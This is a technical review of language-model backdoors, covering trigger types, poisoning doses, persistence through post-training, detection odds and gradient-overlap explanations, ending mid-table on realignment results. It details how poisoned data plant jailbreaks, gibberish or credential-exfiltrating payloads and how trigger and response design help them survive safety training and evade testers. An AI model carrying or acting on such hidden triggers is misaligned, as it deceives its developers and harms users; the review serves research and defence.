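# How trigger design affects whether a language-model backdoor survives post-training and red-teaming

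## What is a language-model backdoor, and how is its survival measured?

A language-model backdoor is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have studied payloads such as gibberish, slanted answers about a politician or a company, leaks of a confidential prompt, insecure code, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the idea from BadNets, a 2019 attack on image classifiers, to later attacks that made text classifiers return a wrong label whenever a chosen word appeared.

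A backdoor does little harm if later training removes it or a tester finds it before release. These are separate outcomes, and the choice of trigger may affect both. Comparing triggers requires some definitions, and a few of the standard ones are imprecise.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible output y, given an input x. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a scanner for backdoored models, start from the definition of a backdoor as a conditional policy:

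p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the model's ordinary (baseline) behaviour, and p_t is the target behaviour that the attacker wants. The trigger "in x" need not be a string of characters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats triggers as "a class of conditional patterns rather than a single string". On that reading, the condition can be any yes-or-no test on the input that the model has learned to apply, such as "contains this word" or "is about bees".

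In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer geography questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, a short phrase came before the question, and the models learned to agree with the user in those cases. A working backdoor makes the model go along with the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase appears. When the phrase is absent, the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before.

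### Where poison can enter

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. An attacker can reach this stage by publishing documents and waiting for a crawler to collect them. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add text up to a fixed budget, but who cannot choose when it is used in pretraining and knows nothing about the training that follows.

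Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines its usual stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model π on prompts x paired with good responses y by minimising −log π(y | x). Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches refusal and good behaviour, for instance by pairing harmful requests with refusals. Anyone who supplies some of the pairs can attach a payload to prompts that contain a trigger. This is plausible because developers often gather such data from outside contractors, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out.

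Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. One method trains a reward model r to score responses by maximising log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, often with PPO, then trains the assistant to earn higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its fine-tuned starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. With either method, an attacker who can alter which response is labelled as preferred can make training favour the payload. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as the command-line tasks in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), and this stage has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt.

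All of these routes go through data, but when several sites train one model together, an attacker can also tamper with what the sites send each other. In data-parallel training, each site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data, and sends out the resulting changes. In pipeline-parallel training, each site holds only some of the layers and passes activations, the intermediate results of the computation, to neighbouring sites. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of one of four blocks of layers in a one-billion-parameter model. The attacker could not control the dataset or read the prompts or generated text. The finished model still answered 94% of unsafe prompts when the trigger was present. Because the training data were clean, inspecting them would not have revealed the backdoor.

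### One payload, four kinds of trigger

Suppose several backdoors have the same harmless payload, which makes the model answer English questions in French, and differ only in the condition that triggers it. Souly and colleagues used nearly the same payload, a switch to German.

A model with a fixed-phrase trigger might, for example, answer in French whenever the input contains the made-up word "velmorine". Attackers usually choose a rare phrase so that nobody triggers the backdoor by accident, but the phrase doesn't have to be rare. Hu and colleagues also tested file paths containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker putting them there.

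A trigger can also be the meaning or style of the input. A semantic trigger might be the topic of beekeeping, so that the model answers a question about hives in French however the user words it. A stylistic trigger depends on how the input is written, regardless of topic, and could be the style of a stiff formal letter or a certain sentence structure.

A composite trigger needs two or more cues together. The model might answer in French only if a question is about beekeeping and is written as a formal letter, and answer in English if just one of those cues is present. A temporal trigger depends on time, so the model might switch to French when the prompt states a date in 2031 or mentions news that the model recognises as later than its training data.

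These four families do not cover every trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that depends on the length of the input, and two of the models tested learned it perfectly.

Papers use the same terms for different kinds of triggers. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call a trigger "syntactic" when it consists of specific tokens, either a fixed phrase or a combination of fixed phrases. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, a syntax-based trigger is a sentence structure, which can contain any words. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, also use "syntax" for structure, and they group topic, style and structure under "triggerless" attacks, as does *Plato's Form* (2026). A "triggerless" backdoor in this sense still has a trigger, but the trigger is not a fixed string.

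### What the measurements mean

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. If 180 of 200 English questions containing "velmorine" get French answers, the ASR is 90%.

Clean accuracy is measured on inputs without the trigger, but papers define it in two ways. Souly and colleagues measure how often the model correctly withholds the payload. Khilar measures how often the model answers correctly, and *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses the term for general performance on clean samples. A model with a language-switching backdoor could score perfectly on the first measure by always staying in English, yet answer geography questions less accurately than before.

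Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a lookalike trigger that don't set off the payload. Lookalikes such as "velmorin" often do set it off, making the model produce French. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a five-token trigger and found that they could set off the payload in every model family they tested, though to very different degrees. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time.

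The payload affects how well researchers can measure a backdoor's survival. A pretrained model without safety training continues harmful text by default, so a backdoor for harmful compliance can't be observed until after post-training. Souly and colleagues chose a language switch as the payload because it is abnormal at every stage of training, easy to score, and largely independent of the model's capability.

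Persistence is the share of the ASR that remains after further training on clean data:

persistence = ASR after the clean training ÷ ASR before it.

A fall from 90% to 45% is a persistence of 50%. Zhang and colleagues use a looser standard and call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with unpoisoned models. The ratio is more informative but has its own problems:

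- It depends on when the first measurement happens. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, ASR was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format, and it rose once fine-tuning taught the format. Measured from pretraining, persistence would come out above 100%.
- A high ratio can describe a weak backdoor. For one rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues report 13.1% after fine-tuning and 10.5% at the end of post-training, a persistence of 80%. They also count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 10.5% on that measure would mean about 0.35% per attempt.
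- The amount of clean training matters, and not in a simple way. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor fade faster than another at first and yet stand higher after 3,000 steps.

An ASR near zero also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training reduced a fine-tuned backdoor to almost nothing, and that poisoning the reward model alone had little effect. When they combined the fine-tuned backdoor with a poisoned reward model, the payload came back. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. That seems right for their models, and it means that persistence, as usually measured, describes a model's behaviour and not what remains in its weights.

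### Surviving and staying hidden

A backdoor that survives training can still be easy to find. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that resisted standard safety training. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models with similar backdoors only the formatting markers that come before a user's message, the models often output the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. For Khilar's fixed-phrase triggers, a calculation on the suspect model's weights identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary cases, without running the model.

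A well-hidden backdoor can also fail to survive post-training. Before preference training, the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts and almost never appeared without the trigger, so the model would have passed a standard safety test. Clean preference training still disabled the backdoor.

In this literature, "stealth" can describe either the model or the data. Zhao and colleagues use it mainly for poisoned samples that read naturally enough to get past a filter. Stealth in this sense is only weak evidence that a tester would miss the backdoor in the finished model.

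How likely is a tester to stumble on a trigger by luck? Let p be the chance that one prompt contains the trigger and n the number of prompts, each drawn independently. One prompt misses with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the probability that at least one of n prompts produces a behaviour as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability for prompt i and can differ between prompts. If every p_i equals p, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n.

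The number of prompts a tester needs to find a backdoor depends heavily on its trigger. As a hypothetical example, if the trigger is the topic of beekeeping and one test prompt in a thousand concerns it, about 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the prompt must also be a formal letter, and one prompt in a thousand takes that form whatever its topic, then p, the chance that a prompt contains the trigger, drops to one in a million, and the tester needs about three million prompts. One of Khilar's trigger phrases is four tokens long, from a vocabulary of 49,152, so a random four-token guess matches it with a probability of roughly 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too low for any realistic number of guesses to find it. If the trigger is future news, p is zero in any test set written before the news happens, unless the testers invent future news themselves.

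Hitting the trigger also reveals the backdoor only if the payload appears, which scales p down by the ASR, and somebody notices it. A switch to French is easier to notice than a slightly negative tone about one company. Imprecise triggers raise p, because every lookalike that also activates the backdoor adds to it. Further clean training can make an imprecise trigger more precise. Souly and colleagues found that near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly during further clean pretraining while ASR fell only slowly, which left a somewhat weaker backdoor that was harder to hit by accident.

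Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of at least one hit, while a million user queries have a 63% chance. Real red teams do not prompt at random, so a competent search should do at least as well as the formula predicts.

### Why triggers are hard to compare

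If a semantic trigger survives in one paper and a fixed phrase does not survive in another, the choice of trigger may not have caused the difference, because at least five other things vary between studies.

The payload affects whether a backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, but one that made it comply with harmful requests did not. The number of poisoned examples also matters, more than their percentage of the training data, which is what papers often report. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training stage matters too, because poison introduced early is followed by more clean training.

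Model size has no consistent effect across studies. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rate (ASR) rose with size in every configuration. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that simple poisoning reliably implanted backdoors only in the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no steady trend.

The insertion method may be the easiest factor to overlook. Ersoy and colleagues inserted the same trigger and payload into the same model in two ways. Safety training removed one version of the backdoor but left the other working on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. Seeing only one of these results could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about the trigger.

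Even careful comparisons of triggers can change more than the trigger. Hu and colleagues used the same models, payload and training pipeline for two triggers, a rare string and a file path, but they tested the string inside a block of pasted context and the path inside the user's own request. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of token-based and semantic triggers within one framework, but one of their token-based attacks directly adjusts the model's internal representation of the trigger words, while the semantic attacks work through the training examples. Comparing that attack with the semantic ones therefore changes both the trigger and the method of insertion.

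## Does post-training erase a fixed-phrase backdoor planted earlier?

Post-training sometimes erases a fixed-phrase backdoor, and the payload seems to matter at least as much as the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a backdoor fine-tuned into a model can survive safety training. They installed their backdoors with a dedicated round of fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which most outside attackers could never do. Their result left open whether a backdoor planted by poisoned data scattered through a web crawl would last as long.

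### The first test in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test in October 2024. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They argue that an outsider could feasibly place that much poison, because earlier research estimated that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from. Multiplying the two gives a little under 0.3% of the corpus, more than the 0.1% they used.

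They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Both stages used the same two datasets, one of helpful conversations and one chosen for safety. They tested four payloads, each in its own set of models.

The gibberish payload survived both stages of post-training almost intact. The team counted a response as gibberish if a separate judge model gave it a perplexity above 100, which loosely means the judge assigned the average token a probability below 1%. By this measure, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts and, without the trigger, were indistinguishable from clean models.

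Prompt leaking, where the model repeats confidential text from its context, also survived, but the backdoor's effect is harder to measure because clean models leak prompts too if a user asks cleverly enough. A fair comparison is between a poisoned model given its trigger and a clean model given a handwritten extraction request. In that comparison, the poisoned models with more than one billion parameters leaked more than the clean ones, but the smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less.

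Changed beliefs also survived post-training. The poisoned data consistently favoured one side of each of 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. After post-training, the models still tended to assign a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite on questions they had not seen. This attack had no trigger phrase, so anyone who asked about the topic would encounter the bias. The result shows that poison from pretraining can outlast post-training, but the attack isn't strictly a backdoor, and its survival isn't evidence about fixed phrases.

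The jailbreak, which should have made the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive post-training. A safety classifier showed no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models. But the trigger still often made responses incoherent.

The models may also never have learned the jailbreak properly. They were pretrained for only about 5% of the full run for their model family, and Zhang and colleagues suspect they were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer when triggered. Nobody can measure a jailbreak until a model has learned to refuse, so the experiment cannot show whether safety training erased the backdoor or the models never fully learned it.

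The team also tested lower poisoning rates for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it was still clearly effective after post-training at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

### How few documents it takes

Percentages can mislead when models grow, because larger models usually train on more text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker's job grows too. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for spending computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. Each combination received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every run with three random seeds:

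8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The payload was again gibberish. With 100 documents the attack failed, while 250 were enough at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and its poisoned share was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If attackers needed 0.1% of the corpus, the share used in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, they would have to place roughly 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model.

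The two studies agree better than their percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues' lowest clearly effective dose was a million tokens, and the next dose down, 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. Souly and colleagues' dose of 420,000 tokens falls between the two. The comparison is rough because the poisoned documents differed in form and length.

Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of the 72 models. Their figure of 250 documents therefore describes how easily an attacker can plant a gibberish backdoor, and quoting it as the number needed to compromise a finished assistant would be a mistake.

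### Slow decay and sharp drops

Souly and colleagues studied persistence in separate experiments, mostly with the payload that switches the model's output from English to German. For pretraining, they used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate checkpoints. They poisoned a nearly finished checkpoint, then trained it on clean text for the rest of its original schedule, about a thousand steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the rate drops about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100, so each further drop of the same size takes far more training.

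Alignment data weakened the backdoor much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. These examples train the model not to produce German, and they don't need to include the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 100 examples cut the ASR sharply, and 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not general instruction training came first.

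The Pythia results are the most informative because the model and payload stayed the same while the clean data changed. A thousand steps of pretraining on about a million passages of ordinary text only weakened the backdoor, while the alignment stage nearly removed it with 2,000 short examples. The learning rate and fine-tuning method also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to those settings alone.

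Souly and colleagues knew that the payload was a switch to German and wrote their alignment data accordingly. A real developer who didn't know this would have no reason to train a model on German questions with English answers. Safety training has the same advantage only against payloads its designers already worry about, most obviously harmful compliance.

Enough untargeted data can also remove a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They put all the poisoned examples at the start and followed them with harmless instruction data containing no refusals. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero.

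### Why the payload matters

These results make more sense with a small calculation from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Let L be the backdoor loss, the average of −log p(payload | triggered input). A low L means that the model has learned the backdoor firmly. After one small step of clean training, the loss is approximately

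L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c),

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and g_c is the gradient of the clean training loss. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L rises, and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor hardly changes.

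A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. A triggered jailbreak prompt is the same kind of request with a few tokens added, but the backdoor makes the model comply. Unless the model distinguishes the two cases well, an update that makes it more likely to refuse one will also make it more likely to refuse the other, so the product should be strongly negative.

A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish is different because safety data contains neither the trigger nor strings of random characters. Safety data does reward coherent text, but a poisoned model already writes coherently when the trigger is absent, leaving little error for training to correct. Post-training should therefore have almost no effect on the backdoor. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not measure gradients in their 2024 experiments, but it fits the pattern they found.

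Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor in coding agents of 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a fixed comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. The attack success rate was 100% immediately after insertion. After the team fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean coding sessions, it fell to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. By their measure, the clean and backdoor gradients opposed each other in all three models.

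That clean data showed an agent issuing sensible commands while reading code, which is the situation where the trigger appears. None of it was about safety. Post-training's effect on a backdoor seems to depend on whether the clean examples cover the situations where the payload would appear and show the model doing something else. Refusals do this for jailbreaks, and ordinary coding sessions do it for malicious commands issued while coding.

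The reinforcement learning that followed changed little. Zhan and colleagues rewarded the agents for solving software problems, and after 150 steps the ASR was 7%, 20% and 8%. This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour that the model produces during training. If the trigger never appears, the model doesn't produce the payload, so there is nothing to penalise. The ASR depended more on where the trigger appeared. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session, the 7-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command only 2% of the time, while the largest agent went from 6% before reinforcement learning to 12% after it. With 100 test cases per setting, that rise could be partly noise.

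Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor if its payload earns reward. They expect the same training to suppress payloads that lower the reward.

Preference training opposes a jailbreak more directly because it compares safer responses with more harmful ones. This is consistent with the results of Sanderson and colleagues, who found that clean DPO and clean PPO both almost completely suppressed a fixed-phrase jailbreak backdoor in all four of their models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

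Their conclusion that such training only deactivates the backdoor needs a qualification. The backdoor came back when they poisoned the preference stage itself, which shows that it was still present when that stage began, but not that it would remain after a clean stage. A three-stage experiment on a Llama model came closer to testing that. The team applied clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model, but this did not revive the original backdoor. In that model, at least, clean preference training did more lasting damage to the backdoor than "deactivated" implies.

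### A jailbreak that survived realignment

If jailbreaks disappear because they conflict so directly with safety data, a jailbreak that conflicts less should last longer. A different team, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, reported evidence for this in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (November 2026). They redesigned the triggered response to differ less from the model's normal safe behaviour, then compared this backdoor with conventional jailbreak backdoors on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, before and after realignment, a further round of safety fine-tuning.

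Realignment cut the success rate of a conventional backdoor from 95.2% to 0%, and that of another with a longer trigger from 97.1% to 14.4%. The backdoor with a redesigned response fell only from 98.6% to 98.1%. In these results, the form of the response mattered much more than the length of the trigger.

The comparison is not well controlled, because the team reproduced each older attack with its original recipe and did not match the triggers. In a better-controlled second experiment on their own design, they kept the trigger but dropped one component of the training objective. The backdoor initially worked 96.2% of the time, but realignment removed it completely. So the redesigned response was not enough by itself, and how the model learned it also mattered. Both experiments suggest that durability is not a fixed property of the trigger.

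Longer realignment did eventually work. The team tracked its effect on the backdoor and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Passes through the realignment data | ASR | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 38.1% |

The model lost 9.1 points over seven passes. More than half of that loss came in the first three passes, which barely affected the backdoor. Some of the loss may therefore come from this particular realignment recipe, and a developer with better data might lose less. The table also shows that stopping early is risky, because a developer who saw little improvement after three passes could reasonably have concluded that realignment was useless.

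Zhang, Sun and colleagues also retested a publicly released sleeper-agents model based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its attack success rate on 88 coding and security requests fell from 93.2% to 92.0% after realignment. This supports the original finding at a fairly small scale, although one specialised removal method and simple pruning of the model's less important weights each reduced the rate to zero.

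### Insertion, dose and model size

The way poisoned documents are written, as well as the payload, can also affect whether a backdoor survives. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Their payload made a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They wrote the poisoned documents in two ways, keeping the trigger, payload and dose the same. For the file-path trigger in their largest model, the final attack success rate, counting any success in 32 attempts, was 3.2% with one way of writing the documents and 92.7% with the other. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0% and 10.5%.

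In the more successful version with the file path, the ASR barely changed during post-training, at 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The safety data came from the collection Zhang and colleagues had used when their jailbreak failed to survive. That collection mixes ordinary requests for help with harmful ones, and few of its conversations are likely to resemble a shell command in a routine technical task. But the backdoor also survived ordinary command-line training, so overlap between the clean data and the backdoor's setting doesn't guarantee removal. Training on clean coding sessions removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' agents, but that backdoor had been fine-tuned into an existing model, whereas Hu and colleagues' models learned theirs throughout pretraining.

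Dose matters more for this payload than it did for gibberish. Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoned share for the rare string in their 4-billion-parameter model, using one training run per dose. The final ASR was 20.0% at 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the total that gave Souly and colleagues a reliable gibberish backdoor before any post-training. The slight rise in ASR at that dose is probably noise. This payload may take more examples to learn because the model must produce an exact command in the right format, whereas for gibberish it only has to stop making sense.

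Studies disagree on whether model size affects how well a backdoor survives. With the file path as the trigger, Hu and colleagues' final attack success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend between 3 billion and 30 billion. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study, size had a clear effect only for prompt leaking. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest, so the larger models were also less fully trained.

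Many of these comparisons may be affected by differences in how firmly the backdoors were learned, because the backdoor loss L can keep falling after the attack success rate (ASR) reaches 100%. Zhan and colleagues prepared versions of one backdoored model that differed in L while the gradient product stayed roughly constant. After identical clean fine-tuning, ASR was 23% for the most weakly learned versions and up to 95% for the most firmly learned. When Souly and colleagues spread the same poison through training in different ways, every version began near 100% ASR, but the backdoors then decayed at different rates. Two triggers that both score 100% before post-training may therefore differ in backdoor loss, and a fair test of which one lasts longer would match them on both loss and ASR.

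## Why would the choice of trigger change how easily training erases it?

The effect of clean training on a backdoor depends on the dot product of the backdoor and clean-data gradients, g_b · g_c. Its magnitude tends to be large when the model represents triggered and clean prompts similarly, and its sign depends on whether the clean data make the payload more or less likely. The choice of trigger can affect both. An unusual trigger can make a prompt look less like clean text to the model, which tends to shrink the product. A common trigger may appear in the clean data, so training directly changes how likely the payload is to follow it.

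### What clean text can reach

A language model first looks up each token in a table of input embeddings, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model's layers then combine and transform those rows, and a table of output embeddings turns the result into a score for each possible next token.

If a trigger token never appears in the clean data, and the model keeps its input and output embedding tables separate, the clean loss does not depend on the trigger's input row, so that row's gradient is zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models have hardly trained on, points out that only weight decay can change such a row.

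Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, whatever the data. With learning rates η₁ to η_T and a decay strength λ, a row with no gradient keeps this fraction of its length after T steps:

(1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ).

Over a full pretraining run, weight decay can shrink a token's embedding row almost to zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found 251 such rows in an open model trained on about 5 trillion tokens. Nearly all had shrunk to a length of around 3 × 10⁻¹², and none of those tokens appeared in a 364-million-token sample of the training data.

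Post-training is usually much shorter and uses lower learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay strength of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives 0.998, so the row loses about 0.2% of its length. Decay can still have unexpected effects. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports adding Indian-language tokens to a model and setting the old rows' gradients to zero to try to keep them fixed. Weight decay moved the rows anyway, and English scores fell to near-random levels while the training loss looked normal.

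The zero-gradient argument fails for the many models that use one table for both input and output. Suppose such a model has computed a vector h from the text so far, and the correct next token is not the trigger token t. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives the gradient on t's output row as p_t h, where p_t is the probability that the model assigned to t. Each step therefore pushes the row away from h, even though t never appears. The push is small for a rare token because p_t is small. But output gradients seem to have a large effect on shared tables overall. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that shared tables end up more similar to separate output tables than to separate input tables.

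A rare trigger often consists of common tokens. A tokenizer would probably split the made-up word "velmorine" into several pieces, each of which occurs in ordinary words. Clean training then updates the input embeddings of those pieces, but it doesn't train the model on the pieces in that order.

Keeping the trigger's embedding row fixed only guarantees that the trigger enters the network in the same form as before. The backdoor also depends on the layers above to recognise the trigger and produce the payload, and clean training keeps changing those layers because they process all other text too.

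### A one-layer example

A single-layer model illustrates how an update on ordinary text can disturb the response to a trigger. The numbers in this example do not correspond to any real model.

Let the model give the payload a score of w · x, where x is a vector that represents the input and w holds the weights. During clean training on x, let e be the error in that score, which is positive when the score is too high. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

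w(after) = w − η e x.

Now let u be the direction that represents the trigger. Its payload score becomes

w(after) · u = w · u − η e (x · u).

The shift is proportional to x · u, the overlap between the clean input and the trigger. If both vectors have length 1, the overlap is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If η e = 0.1, an overlap of 0.5 lowers the trigger's score by 0.05 per step, while an overlap of 0.02 lowers it by 0.002. If the error stayed the same, erasing a payload score of 4 would take 80 steps at the higher overlap and 2,000 at the lower one.

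The error shrinks during training, however, because each step also lowers the score of x itself. Once that score is correct, training on x has no further effect. The trigger's total fall in score is therefore the overlap times the fall in the clean score. If the clean score needs to fall by 2, the trigger's score falls by 1 with an overlap of 0.5 and by 0.04 with an overlap of 0.02. Neither is enough to erase a trigger score of 4. Clean text that the model already handles correctly should do little to weaken a backdoor, even if it closely resembles the trigger. Low overlap and low error could both help explain why ordinary pretraining text weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor so slowly.

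The example also connects to the gradient product. In this model the backdoor gradient is e_b u and the clean gradient is e_c x, where e_b and e_c are the two errors, so

g_b · g_c = e_b e_c (x · u).

When the overlap is positive, the signs of the errors determine whether clean training weakens or strengthens the backdoor. The backdoor weakens if the attacker's training raises the payload score and clean training lowers it, because the errors then have opposite signs. It strengthens if clean training also raises the score.

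Overlap also hurts the attacker because training the payload on u raises the payload score of clean text x as well, again in proportion to x · u. If the trigger resembles ordinary text, the payload can therefore leak (appear without the trigger) unless the attacker also trains the model on examples where the payload should not appear.

Larger networks have a similar formula. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training step on one input changes a model's log-probabilities on another by −η A K G plus smaller terms. K measures how similar the two inputs' gradients are, G is the error on the training example, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), K stayed fairly stable during training in an experiment with handwritten digits, and G changed gradually in a separate example.

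The one-layer example still leaves out a lot:

- In a deep network, training also changes the lower layers, so the vector that represents the trigger moves.
- Most language models train with a version of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. A small gradient that keeps pointing the same way can produce almost as large a step as a big one, so the ratio of 25 would not hold.
- The "smaller terms" may not stay small. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning does not automatically stay close to its linear approximation, although a penalty on moving away from the pretrained model can keep it there.
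- A trigger need not be a single direction. One based on meaning may leave a broader footprint inside the network.

### Longer triggers under realignment

If overlap matters, a trigger that makes the whole prompt look different to the model should survive longer. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) tested something close to this by planting jailbreak backdoors in two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The short triggers were a few words at the end of a harmful request, while the long ones surrounded the request and were longer than it.

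They then realigned each model on 20 harmful requests paired with refusals. For the Llama models they added 400 harmless conversations, which made realignment work better. They repeated this at three levels, with more passes through the data at each. The table gives the attack success rate on 300 harmful requests for two of the triggers, a few random words and a long literary passage:

| Model | Trigger | Before | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
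|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Short | 94.7% | 42.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Long | 96.3% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2, 13B | Short | 97.3% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | Long | 99.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Short | 95.0% | 91.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
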